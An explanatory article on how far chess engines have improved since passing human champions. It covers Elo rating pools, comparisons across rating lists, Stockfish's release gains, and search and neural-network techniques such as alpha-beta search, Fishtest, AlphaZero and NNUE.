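# How far AI capability kept rising after passing the best humans

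## What does it mean for a program to pass the best humans, and how is its lead measured?

Computer programs passed the best human chess players between 1997 and about 2006, and have kept improving since. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine IBM built only to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. In 2006 a program on an ordinary computer beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in the last major match between a person and a machine. Today a chess engine, a program that chooses moves, can beat any grandmaster while running on a mobile phone. Programs in Go and several other games also passed the best humans and kept improving.

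A superhuman program is one that is reliably better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. Before programs reached that level, people could roughly judge a program's strength by the strongest human it could play evenly with. A superhuman program's opponents are other programs, and the numbers that describe its lead need careful reading.

### The Elo formula

Most claims about the lead use Elo ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, followed in 1970. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet:

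expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The letter d stands for the first player's lead in rating points. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, so the expected score is an average number of points per game. An expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws. After each event, the player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score.

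The table applies the formula to four leads. Elo preferred the normal (bell-shaped) curve to this formula, and the last column gives the values he took from that curve in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). The two versions differ little except at large leads.

| Lead in points | Expected score | Points won for each point lost | Elo's own table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
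| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |

The third column explains the shape of the formula. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, derives it from betting odds. If one player beats a typical opponent at odds of 6 to 1 and another does so at 2 to 1, the natural guess is that the first beats the second at odds of 6 divided by 2, or 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns that division into a subtraction, and the rating scale is 400 times the logarithm of the odds. Elo chose the multiplier so that a gap of 200 points, which American players already treated as the width of one class, would correspond to an expected score of about 75% for the stronger player.

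Every 400 points of rating therefore multiplies the odds by ten, whether the players are beginners or champions. The formula doesn't measure how hard those points were to gain or how much better the moves became, so equal steps in rating can't be read as equal amounts of skill. Elo compared his scale to those for earthquakes and loudness, which also lack natural fixed points, and held that only differences on it are meaningful. A player rated 2800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1400.

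Even with that caution, the scale gives a sense of how far ahead the engines are. In the Buffalo notes, eleven 200-point classes separate an adult beginner from the world champion, and about four more separate the champion from the best engines.

Large leads are hard to measure directly. As Elo pointed out, a player who wins every game has no definite rating, because the formula gives an infinite lead. When a score is nearly perfect, a little luck can change the estimated lead a lot. A score of 99 out of 100 implies a lead of about 800 points, but if the loser drew two more games, the score would fall to 98 and the lead to about 680. Testers therefore link distant players through a chain of opponents, each fairly close in strength to the next.

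### Rating pools

A rating is meaningful only within its pool, the set of players whose games determine one another's ratings. If FIDE gave every player 500 extra points, the predicted results of their games would not change. How well ratings from two pools can be compared depends on the players who compete in both. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan was correctly rated 2366 by FIDE and 2473 by the United States federation.

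Engines now play almost only other engines. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the manual of a commercial chess program, warns that engine ratings rest purely on games between computers. The best-known link between engine and human ratings is the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has tested chess programs since the 1980s. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which gives the rating of each year's top engine, derives from that list, and its compilers copied the values up to 2019 by hand from a video.

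The Swedish testers occasionally adjusted their list to match human ratings. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*, a page on the association, lists cuts of 49 and 23 points around 1985, about 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000. Every correction was downward, and together they came to roughly 280 points. The testers made the last one because the top engines were rated too high compared with people. The page lists no correction after 2000. It is hard to say whether a new check would lead to another cut, because no person can now score enough points against a top engine to make such a check possible.

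Weak engines that people sometimes beat could still be used for a check, but the lists disagree most at that level. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman compared two lists that agree at around 3500 points. For engines at the level of strong amateurs, between about 2100 and 2400, one list ran 200 to 250 points above the other, and he traced the gap to the software that turns results into ratings. A contributor to the forum thread *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?* instead started from the engine inside Pocket Fritz 4, which the contributor said was the last to enter a human tournament. An engine list puts Stockfish 13, a much later program, 828 points above it. That is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two programs, but its link to human ratings rests on a single tournament.

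Some testers no longer compare engine ratings with human ones. Pohl (2026), who runs one of the engine lists, assigns the program Stockfish 19 a fixed rating of 3905 points. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings have not been realistic on the human scale since engines became superhuman. On other lists, the earlier version Stockfish 17.1 had about 3600 points in one group's slower games and almost 3800 in its fast ones. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) gives it 4081 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Each rating is correct within its own pool, but subtracting the world champion's rating of just over 2800 gives a different lead each time.

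A 200-point rating gap does not mean quite the same thing among people as among engines. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared the Elo formula with about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Human underdogs scored somewhat better than the formula predicts, while engine underdogs scored somewhat worse. Equally rated people drew 35% to 55% of their games and equally rated engines 46% to 84%, with more draws at higher ratings. Human ratings also handle large gaps crudely. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, an article on FIDE's expectancy tables, notes that a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent still had an expected score of only 92%, the same as for a 400-point gap.

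These problems don't affect comparisons within one pool. Pohl's trials run to 3,000 games for each version, which leaves an error of about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to track progress from year to year, but not from week to week. In November 2026, for example, Pohl recorded a gain of 4 points for a new test version over the previous week's, which could be chance. The evidence that engines are much stronger than they were in 2006 is therefore solid, but the figure of 800 points above the world champion is a rough conversion.

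### Three crossings

The crossing is the date when a program first becomes superhuman. In chess, people may mean any of at least three events, which happened years apart.

One way for a program to pass the best humans is to beat a top player in a match. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, after an earlier version lost to him 4–2 the year before. Six games prove little about strength. If two equally strong players drew half their games, each would win about 39 of every 100 six-game matches. Elo wanted at least thirty games before placing reasonable confidence in a rating. The result also depended on conditions. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveling the Playing Field* that Deep Blue had stored opening moves, which a human player may not consult during a game, and that Kasparov complained he had not been able to study its earlier games. They argue that no contest between a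 person and a machine can be completely fair, since the two differ in computing power, experience, fatigue and much else. That seems right, and it is why a claim that a program is superhuman should state the conditions.

A more demanding milestone is for a program to become the favourite against every living person. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by the research group AI Impacts, dates this to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 points on the Swedish list. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point lead gives an expected score of only 0.57 and is half the size of the correction the Swedish testers had made in 2000, so the list alone is not enough to establish the year. Three matches between top players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended level, and programs won clearly in 2005 and 2006. Together, the ratings and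 match results support a date of about 2006.

The last event comes when human advice stops helping the engine. An engine can beat everyone and still misjudge certain positions that a grandmaster understands, in which case a grandmaster allowed to overrule it would make the pair stronger than the engine alone. The test is to play the engine against the same engine with a human partner. Human advice no longer helps once the partner's interventions lose as many points as they gain. This advice during play is separate from the human knowledge used to build a program. Experts helped write Deep Blue's rules for judging positions. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned in 2017 without any human games, through self-play (training on games against itself), and beat a predecessor that had studied professional games.

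A program can surpass experts on some moves before it can beat a top player in a match. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, narrowly lost a 40-game series to a former world champion in the early 1990s. Yet experts changed a few of their opening moves after watching it play, and later computer analysis supported the changes.

### Which measures can show gains above human level

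Contests between players can measure gains far above human level, because a stronger program can always play a weaker one without human players. But they measure only relative strength, and they are less sensitive to differences when most games end in draws. If two programs both played perfectly, never giving away a result they could have held, no number of games between them would reveal anything more.

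Researchers have worked out perfect play for some games, so they can count a program's mistakes and compare them with a champion's. This is the best measure available because it shows how far the program is from perfect play as well as how far it is from the best humans. It exists only for games, or parts of games, that are small enough to solve. Chess as a whole is too large, but tables of perfect play cover endings with few pieces.

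Outside games, most tests score a system's output against a reference answer supplied by people or an experiment. These tests show progress as long as the reference is more reliable than the system. After that, a system loses marks where it is right and the reference is wrong, and errors in the reference answers, called label noise, set a limit below 100%. That limit can be close to human level simply because humans wrote the answers. Chess has a similar problem. Analysts often grade a player's moves by how often they match an engine's first choice, or by how much value they lose in the engine's judgement. The Buffalo notes use both methods, which work well for people but reach their limit when the player is about as strong as the grading engine, because a stronger player's better moves would be counted as errors.

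### Headroom and the two questions

A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. The best program's lead over people is a lower bound on headroom, and usually the only one available. In 2020, AI Impacts knew of no upper bound on chess performance. Perfect play exists in a finite game such as chess, but nobody has been able to calculate what rating a perfect player would earn in a given pool. Headroom also shrinks as people improve. AI Impacts argues that Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without engines, because top players learn from them.

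For each field, the questions are whether gains slowed after programs passed the best humans and, if so, whether ability itself slowed or only the measured gains did. Measured gains can slow while ability keeps rising if more games end in draws or a program becomes more accurate than the answers used to grade it. Because a chart flattens in either case, telling them apart requires changing the test, for example by giving the weaker side a head start, using positions that are harder to draw, or correcting the reference answers, and then checking whether the differences between old and new programs reappear.

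## How far have chess engines risen since they passed the world champions?

The best chess engines have gained about 700 to 950 rating points since 2006, by which time programs on ordinary computers were favourites against every living player. The highest human rating rose by 31 points in that time, from Kasparov's 2851 to the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The engines gained 35 to 48 points a year, somewhat less than the 58 a year on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2006. The range is wide because testing groups disagree about the size of the gains, even for the same programs. All these points come from games between engines, so they don't measure exactly how much the lead over people has grown.

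### The date of the crossing

The two usual dates for when chess engines passed the world champions are 1997, when Deep Blue won its match, and 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the Swedish list. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, while Rybka earned its rating on a PC with a 1200 MHz Athlon processor, which was slow for 2006.

A faster computer might have made the second date earlier. ChessUSA's *SSDF COMMENTS* lists an earlier leader, Shredder 9.0, at 2821 on the same kind of processor, 30 points below Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the average program on the Swedish testers' list gained 120 points when they brought in faster computers in 2008. A similar change a few years earlier would probably have put Shredder ahead of Kasparov.

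Other rating lists, including the large ones run by the volunteer groups CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament), give other years. In 2006 the best single-processor version of Rybka had 2921 points on CCRL's list but only 2807 on CEGT's. No single-processor program passed 2851 on CEGT's list until Rybka 3 in 2008. The engines on both lists play only one another, so neither list can establish when engines passed the champions. The gains below count from 2006, the year that the match results support.

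### The ratings year by year

The table shows the top rating on each list. The CCRL and CEGT figures come from rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, which runs to October 2021, and are for engines running on one processor. CCRL gives each engine 15 minutes for every 40 moves, and CEGT gives it 20. The Swedish testers allow two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, which is close to the pace of a human tournament. They have changed computers several times, and by December 2020 their newest was an eight-core AMD Ryzen (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*, 2020).

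| Year | Leading engine | CCRL | CEGT | Swedish list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rybka | 2921 | 2807 | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka | 2964 | 2813 | – |
| 2008 | Rybka 3 | 3051 | 2920 | – |
| 2009 | Rybka 3 | 3051 | 2920 | – |
| 2010 | Rybka 4 | 3080 | 2961 | – |
| 2011 | Houdini | 3127 | 3019 | – |
| 2012 | Houdini 3 | 3162 | 3071 | – |
| 2013 | Houdini 4 | 3169 | 3089 | – |
| 2014 | Komodo 8 | 3207 | 3147 | – |
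| 2015 | Komodo 9 | 3261 | 3223 | – |
| 2016 | Stockfish 8 | 3301 | 3313 | – |
| 2017 | asmFish (CCRL), Houdini 6 (CEGT) | 3352 | 3325 | – |
| 2018 | Stockfish 10 (CCRL), Stockfish 9 (CEGT) | 3385 | 3359 | – |
| 2019 | Stockfish (CCRL and CEGT) | 3441 | 3405 | 3529 |
| 2020 | ShashChess 15 (CCRL), Stockfish 12 (CEGT) | 3479 | 3530 | 3558 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | 3506 | 3585 | – |
| 2022 | Lc0 (Swedish list) | – | – | 3575 |
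| 2023 | Lc0 (Swedish list) | – | – | 3610 |

Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) runs on a graphics card, so the last two Swedish figures involve another change of hardware. Its rating of 3610 was the first above 3600 on that list, but *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) notes that it is based on only 297 games.

These are the yearly rates:

| List | Hardware | Period | Points gained | Points a year |
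|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | changing | 1984–2006 | 1,271 | 58 |
| Swedish | changing | 2006–2020 | 656 | 47 |
| Swedish | changing | 2020–2023 | 52 | 17 |
| CCRL | one processor | 2006–2021 | 585 | 39 |
| CCRL | four processors | 2006–2021 | 548 | 37 |
| CEGT | one processor | 2006–2021 | 778 | 52 |
| CEGT | four processors | 2007–2021 | 701 | 50 |

The Swedish series starts at 1631 points in 1984. Its rate of increase before 2006 is uncertain because the testers cut the ratings by a total of roughly 280 points by 2000. If the 1984 figure predates those cuts, the programs gained about 1,550 points against one another by 2006, or 70 a year. AI Impacts puts a program at about 800 points in 1957, based on an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a lower rate of 43 points a year up to 2006. So engines have risen since 2006 at close to their average pace over the previous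 half-century, but probably more slowly than in the two decades just before.

### Why CCRL and CEGT disagree

CCRL and CEGT tested mostly the same engines at similar speeds, yet their totals for 2006–2021 differ by 193 points. Much of the gap probably comes from the software that turns results into ratings. CEGT uses Ordo, which counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, as the Elo formula does. CCRL uses BayesElo, which assumes that the chance of a draw is proportional to the chance of a win multiplied by the chance of a loss. One draw therefore counts as much as a win and a loss together, or two games' worth of evidence that the players are equal.

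BayesElo understates gains among the best engines because they draw most of their games. An engine that wins 25 games out of 100, draws 70 and loses 5 scores 60%, which ordinarily implies a lead of 70 points. If every draw counts as a win plus a loss, as it does in BayesElo, the engine has 95 wins and 75 losses, and its lead shrinks to 41 points. BayesElo stretches its scale to recover part of the difference, but it applies the same stretch to the whole list. On the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May, 46% of all games were draws, but the leading engines drew 75% to 90% of theirs, while engines rated around 2500 drew 20% to 30%. A stretch that suits the average game is therefore too small for the top engines.

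rebel13.nl credits the idea that BayesElo double-counts draws to Larry Kaufman and leaves the question open. The calculation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Computer Chess Index (2026), a site that tests successive versions of Stockfish on one desktop computer, also uses BayesElo. It found that Stockfish 12 gained between 90 and 168 points over Stockfish 11 in 2020, depending on the time limit. CCRL's leader rose by only 38 points that year.

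Measured gains also depend on thinking time. Computer Chess Index measured a gain of 521 points from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18 when each side had 8 seconds a game, and 356 points when each had a little over two minutes. The slow games on the Swedish list also show smaller gaps. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) has Rybka 4 at 3193 and Stockfish 9 at 3437 on the same type of computer, a difference of 244 points, compared with 398 on CEGT's list.

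The gain in rating points from one engine to another therefore has no single correct value. CEGT's method is closer to the standard Elo formula, which is a reason to prefer its total for predicting scores under CEGT's conditions. The smaller totals are probably more accurate for games at tournament speed on strong hardware.

### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish series between 1984 and 2018 and found regular progress except in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead of the trend. At the same time, the testers moved some programs from the 1200 MHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600 with eight times the memory, and Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older Rybka in first place.

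CCRL and CEGT help separate the effect of the new program from that of the new computers because they did not change hardware that year. Their top single-processor ratings rose by 87 and 107 points, a fair estimate of the new program's contribution. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study quoted by AI Impacts, Katja Grace observed that the average Swedish program gained 120 points, roughly the difference between the Swedish jump and the jumps on other lists. So the new computers and the new program probably contributed about equally.

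The later move from the Q6600 to the Ryzen had a smaller effect. The Swedish list of December 2022 includes three engines tested on both computers. The Ryzen added 19 points for Chiron, 37 for Stockfish 9 and 77 for Pedone. The leading engines on the Swedish list gained 656 points from 2006 to 2020. Subtracting 120 for the first change of computer and about 45 for the second leaves roughly 490 points, or about 35 a year, from better programs alone. The 58 a year before 2006 isn't comparable, because it also includes gains from faster computers.

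### Whether anyone reset the scale

The top ratings on CCRL's blitz list in 2021 and 2026 look oddly close, but they may come from different lists, in which case the gap between them would tell us little about how much the best engines improved. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) links to a current blitz list, with two minutes a game plus one second a move, and separately to an archive of an older list, with two minutes for every 40 moves. A hidden recalibration could also explain the close ratings, but a change of list is a simpler explanation, and Banks mentions no general rescaling.

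Ratings also change within a list, because CCRL recalculates every engine's rating whenever it adds games. Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* lists Stockfish 18 at 4103 points in Chess960, and its rating on that list was 4093 in September. CCRL also restarted its list for Chess324, another chess variant, from scratch in 2026.

Comparing old and new engines within one edition of a list avoids the problem. On CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, Rybka 4.1, a successor to the leader of 2010, has 3212 points. Houdini 6, CEGT's leader in 2017, has 3520, and Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, has 3792. The total gain is 580 points in about 15 years, or a little under 40 a year. The rate was roughly 44 a year up to 2017 and 35 a year after that. Stockfish ran on eight processors and the other two on four, so the recent rate is, if anything, too high.

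### Stockfish's reported gains

Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, has led most rating lists since 2016, and its developers publish an estimate of the gain in strength with each release. The table compares their estimates for the last four major versions with independent measurements. Pohl (2026) ran the trials at 30 minutes a game in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, and Computer Chess Index ran the faster ones. The release date for Stockfish 19 comes from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026).

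| Version | Release date | Reported gain over previous major version | Gain at 30 minutes | Gain at about 2½ minutes | Gain at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 June 2023 | up to 50 | – | 22 | 54 |
| 17 | 6 September 2024 | up to 46 | 35 | 17 | 7 |
| 18 | 31 January 2026 | up to 46 | 29 | 27 | 31 |
| 19 | 5 September 2026 | up to 44 | 30 | – | – |

The gains the developers reported between Stockfish 15 and Stockfish 19 add up to 186 points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a smaller lead from a direct match between Stockfish 15 and a build made four days before Stockfish 19's release. The newer program won 223 games, lost 43 and drew 234, a lead of 131 points with an error of about 13. In Pohl's trials, Stockfish 19 leads Stockfish 16 by 94 points, compared with 136 by the developers' figures.

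One reason for the shortfall is that Stockfish's developers test each release under several conditions and report the best result as a gain of "up to" that many points. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025), a post on a computer-chess forum, reported that a November 2025 build gained about 45 points over Stockfish 17 in one of the two standard tests and 40 in the other. One test used a single processor core and the other used eight. Two months later the developers announced Stockfish 18 with a gain of "up to 46". Adding the best result from each release gives a total that no single set of conditions would produce.

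The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Stockfish's developers stated that their figure for version 16 came from self-play against version 15. A new version that differs from its predecessor in a few respects can exploit the errors that those changes fixed, so it may gain less against unrelated engines.

The third problem affects the direct match rather than the sum. Testers usually play each opening twice with colours reversed, and they choose openings that favour one side so that fewer games end in draws. In Next Chess Move's 250 such pairs, the newer build won one game and drew the other 179 times, and won both only three times. An engine that won one and drew one in every pair would score 75%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 191 points. As two versions get further apart in strength, the measured lead levels off near that figure. So 186 is too high as an estimate of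 the total gain since Stockfish 15, and 131 may be somewhat too low.

Adding the gains from smaller releases between the major ones would also be wrong, because the gains for Stockfish 17 and 18 already include them. The Stockfish team claimed up to 27 points for version 16.1 and up to 20 for version 17.1.

These measurements can extend the 2006–2021 totals. Computer Chess Index found a gain of 71 to 144 points, depending on the time limit, from Stockfish 14, the leader in 2021, to Stockfish 18. Pohl's trials add 30 for Stockfish 19. Adding 100 to 175 points to CCRL's 585 and CEGT's 778 gives a gain of about 700 to 950 points since 2006. This is only an estimate because it combines results from separate rating pools.

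### Whether the gains have slowed

The gains Stockfish's developers claim per release show no slowdown. They claimed 50 points for version 6, about 60 for version 7, 50 for version 11 and 36 for version 15, much like their recent claims. But the team chooses when to release a version, and the last four intervals ranged from 7 to 17 months, so steady gains per release don't imply steady gains per year.

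Computer Chess Index is a better guide because it tested every version on the same machine. At a little over two minutes a game, Stockfish gained 54 rating points a year from version 8 in November 2016 to version 13 in February 2021, then 25 a year to version 18 in January 2026. At 8 seconds a game, the rate also roughly halved, from 77 points a year to 38. The BayesElo rating method and frequent draws may account for some of the slowdown.

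Pohl uses Ordo and lopsided openings, which should reduce both problems. In his figures, Stockfish gained about 30 points a year from version 16 to version 19. The rate was roughly 21 a year in the 17 months before Stockfish 18 and 50 a year in the seven months after it. The gain in each period totalled about 30 points with an error of around 10, so the yearly rates are imprecise, but progress was probably faster in the later period.

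## What made chess engines stronger after they passed humans?

Better programs account for nearly all the rating gains on the CCRL and CEGT lists, because both groups keep computing power roughly constant from year to year. Programmers found ways for engines to skip more of the possible moves, and in 2020 they replaced most of Stockfish's handwritten rules for judging positions with a small neural network. From 2013, Stockfish's developers tested each change over thousands of games. Faster computers made that much testing practical and also made engines stronger in actual play.

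### How an engine picks a move

An engine looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies to some depth, where an evaluation function gives each position a score, usually measured in pawns. The engine then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand as a long formula that added up the pieces, with a knight worth about three pawns, and adjusted for features such as an exposed king.

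Suppose the engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

After A, the opponent would choose A1, so A is worth +1. The engine then finds that B1 leads to −2, so B can't be worth more than −2. If B2 scored +9, the opponent would avoid it, and if it scored −9, B would be even worse. The engine plays A either way, so it can skip B2 without changing the result.

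This method is called alpha-beta search. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee itself, here +1. Beta is the highest score the opponent will allow, because the opponent could avoid anything higher by playing a different move earlier. The engine abandons a position as soon as one reply shows that the position's score falls outside these limits.

How much alpha-beta search saves depends on the order in which the engine tries moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two for each side) without pruning means scoring 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. If the engine always tried the best move first, alpha-beta search would need to score only 2 × 35² − 1, or 2,449. Engines get part of this saving by searching one move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that scored best in the previous search. They also keep a table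 of positions they have already scored, since different move orders often lead to the same position.

Even with perfect move ordering, each extra level multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a similar 1991 estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that an engine must be six times as fast to search one level deeper.

### Selective search

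Selective search skips or shortens branches that probably don't matter and uses the time to look deeper elsewhere, so it occasionally changes the chosen move, which alpha-beta search never does. IBM's engineers had concluded from Deep Blue's predecessor that a machine should search more selectively the deeper it goes.

In null-move pruning, the engine analyses what would happen if it passed, which the rules forbid, and the opponent moved twice in a row. If its position still scores above beta, a real move would almost certainly do so too, so the engine drops the branch. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) describes the usual shortcuts. The search after the pass is two levels shallower and checks only whether the score exceeds beta, which takes less work than finding the exact score.

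The reasoning behind null-move pruning fails in zugzwang, a position where every legal move is worse than passing would be. In *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, kbhearn explains the standard safeguard, a second reduced-depth search without the pass, but doubts that it adds much strength because zugzwang is rare. The Stockfish code quoted in Pope's *Null move* also limits the pruning to positions where the side to move has a piece besides its king and pawns, since zugzwang is most common in pawn endings. A comment in that code estimates that null-move pruning adds about 40 rating points.

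Late-move reductions rely on move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. If a late move beats alpha, the engine searches it again at full depth. Stockfish calculates the reduction by multiplying a number that grows with the remaining depth by one that grows with the move's place in the list, so the reduction can reach several levels for a move far down the list in a deep search.

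Stockfish's developers have measured how much some of these rules add to its strength by switching them off. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) reproduces one set of results, from 20,000 fast games per rule with an error of about 3 points. Dropping positions whose score is already far above beta added about 50 points, and skipping unlikely moves near the end of the search added about 200. Eighteen months earlier, the same two rules had added about 30 and 170. Only the margins in the first rule's code had changed since then, and Joost VandeVondele, the developer who ran the tests, attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. The gains from each rule therefore can't be summed to give a total for selective search.

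### Fishtest and the sequential test

Programmers had to choose numbers for each of these rules, such as how many levels to cut, and often couldn't tell whether a choice helped. GNU's chess manual describes two unusual features of its program's search and says it is an open question whether they make the program stronger.

Gary Linscott, a programmer who worked on the chess engine Stockfish, set up Fishtest in 2013 to test whether changes to the engine made it stronger. Volunteers' computers play the current version against one with a single change. By the release of Stockfish 16, its developers could run these tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

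Most useful changes gain only a few Elo points, and testing every change with the same number of games would either waste games on bad changes or be too short to detect slightly good ones. Fishtest uses a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, calls the method the state of the art.

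The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change costs 1.5 points and that it gains 4.5. Each hypothesis implies probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, code from a Go program, combines them with the results so far:

evidence = wins × ln(w₁/w₀) + draws × ln(d₁/d₀) + losses × ln(l₁/l₀)

Here w, d and l are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, with subscript 1 for the hypothesis that the change helps and 0 for the hypothesis that it doesn't. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, testers accept the change when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and reject it when the total falls to −2.94.

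Larry Kaufman, testing the engine Komodo, tried the −1.5 and 4.5 settings on a change that obviously helped, searching eight levels deep instead of seven. The test stopped after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. With those settings, a win adds about 0.025 to the total, a loss subtracts the same amount, and a draw barely changes it, so having 119 more wins than losses brought the total to just over 2.94. Kaufman complained that the result had been beyond doubt long before the test stopped. Linscott, posting as gladius in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that he had chosen the settings for small improvements. At the same rate of draws, a change worth exactly 4.5 points would need about 15,000 games on average.

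Changes usually have to pass a second test in slower games. *Getting SPRT right* includes one contributor's guess that a gain of 2 points in fast games typically becomes about 1.5 in slower ones. If the two tests were independent, a harmful change at the lower limit would pass both about once in 400 tries.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how Fishtest now scores each pair of colour-reversed games as one unit, which gives five possible results and means tests need many fewer games. It also describes a check that identifies volunteers' computers whose results differ too much from the rest.

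Fishtest also tunes the engine's numerical parameters automatically, using a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It moves every parameter up or down at random, plays that version against one with the opposite changes, then shifts all the parameters slightly towards the winner's values. Each match tests every parameter at once, so a step for fifty parameters takes no more games than a step for one.

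Stockfish has become much stronger since 2013, but its own tests overstate the gains, as they do for later versions. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) puts the gap between Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021) at 631 points in the project's tests and 379 on CCRL's list.

### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. It used neither handwritten evaluation nor alpha-beta search. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an expected result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search adds one new position at a time to its tree. On the way down to that position, it follows the move with the highest value of

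Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average expected result of the positions examined so far after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N counts the visits to the current position, n counts the times the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is large for a probable move that the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P and gradually concentrates on those with a high Q. At the end, the program plays the move it tried most.

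AlphaZero began with a random network and trained it entirely through self-play. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities moved closer to how often the search had explored each move, and its predicted results moved closer to the actual outcomes of the games. Search with the network chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network could keep improving by learning from the search.

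DeepMind reported that after nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of 100 Elo points. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move, so it could not spend longer on difficult moves. DeepMind then ran 1,000 games with more memory and three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, reducing its lead to 52 points. AI Impacts estimates AlphaZero's 2017 rating at just under 3500, a number it read from a small figure with unclear labels.

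In the longer match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero made up for searching a thousand times fewer positions by evaluating them much better. But AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores, and there is no agreed way to judge whether two such machines are equal.

DeepMind never released the program. In 2018 Linscott and others started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, and volunteers' computers generated its training games. It beat Stockfish in a 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between engines.

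### NNUE

A network like AlphaZero's was far too slow for alpha-beta search. Its published dimensions imply about 1.5 billion multiplications per position, while Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second. Yu Nasu, a programmer of shogi (Japanese chess) engines, solved the problem in 2018 with a design called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network).

In the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020, each input stands for one fact, such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1". There are 64 king squares, 64 squares for the other piece and ten kinds of piece, which gives 40,960 possible inputs from each side's point of view. No more than 30 of them can be true at once. Every input has a list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the lists of the inputs that are true.

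When the knight moves from g1 to f3, one input becomes false and another becomes true. The engine can correct the old sum without starting again:

new sum = old sum − weights for the knight on g1 + weights for the knight on f3

The update takes 1,024 additions, while calculating both sides' sums from scratch would take up to 15,360. The weights are whole numbers, so no rounding errors build up. Only a king move forces a full recalculation, and only for that king's side, because every input on that side includes the king's square. The remaining layers need about 17,000 multiplications of small whole numbers, and a modern processor performs dozens of those at a time.

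The method suits alpha-beta search because each new position differs by a single move from the one before it. When the search takes a move back, it returns to a stored sum. The network can capture complicated patterns even when its inputs change little, because the later layers combine those inputs.

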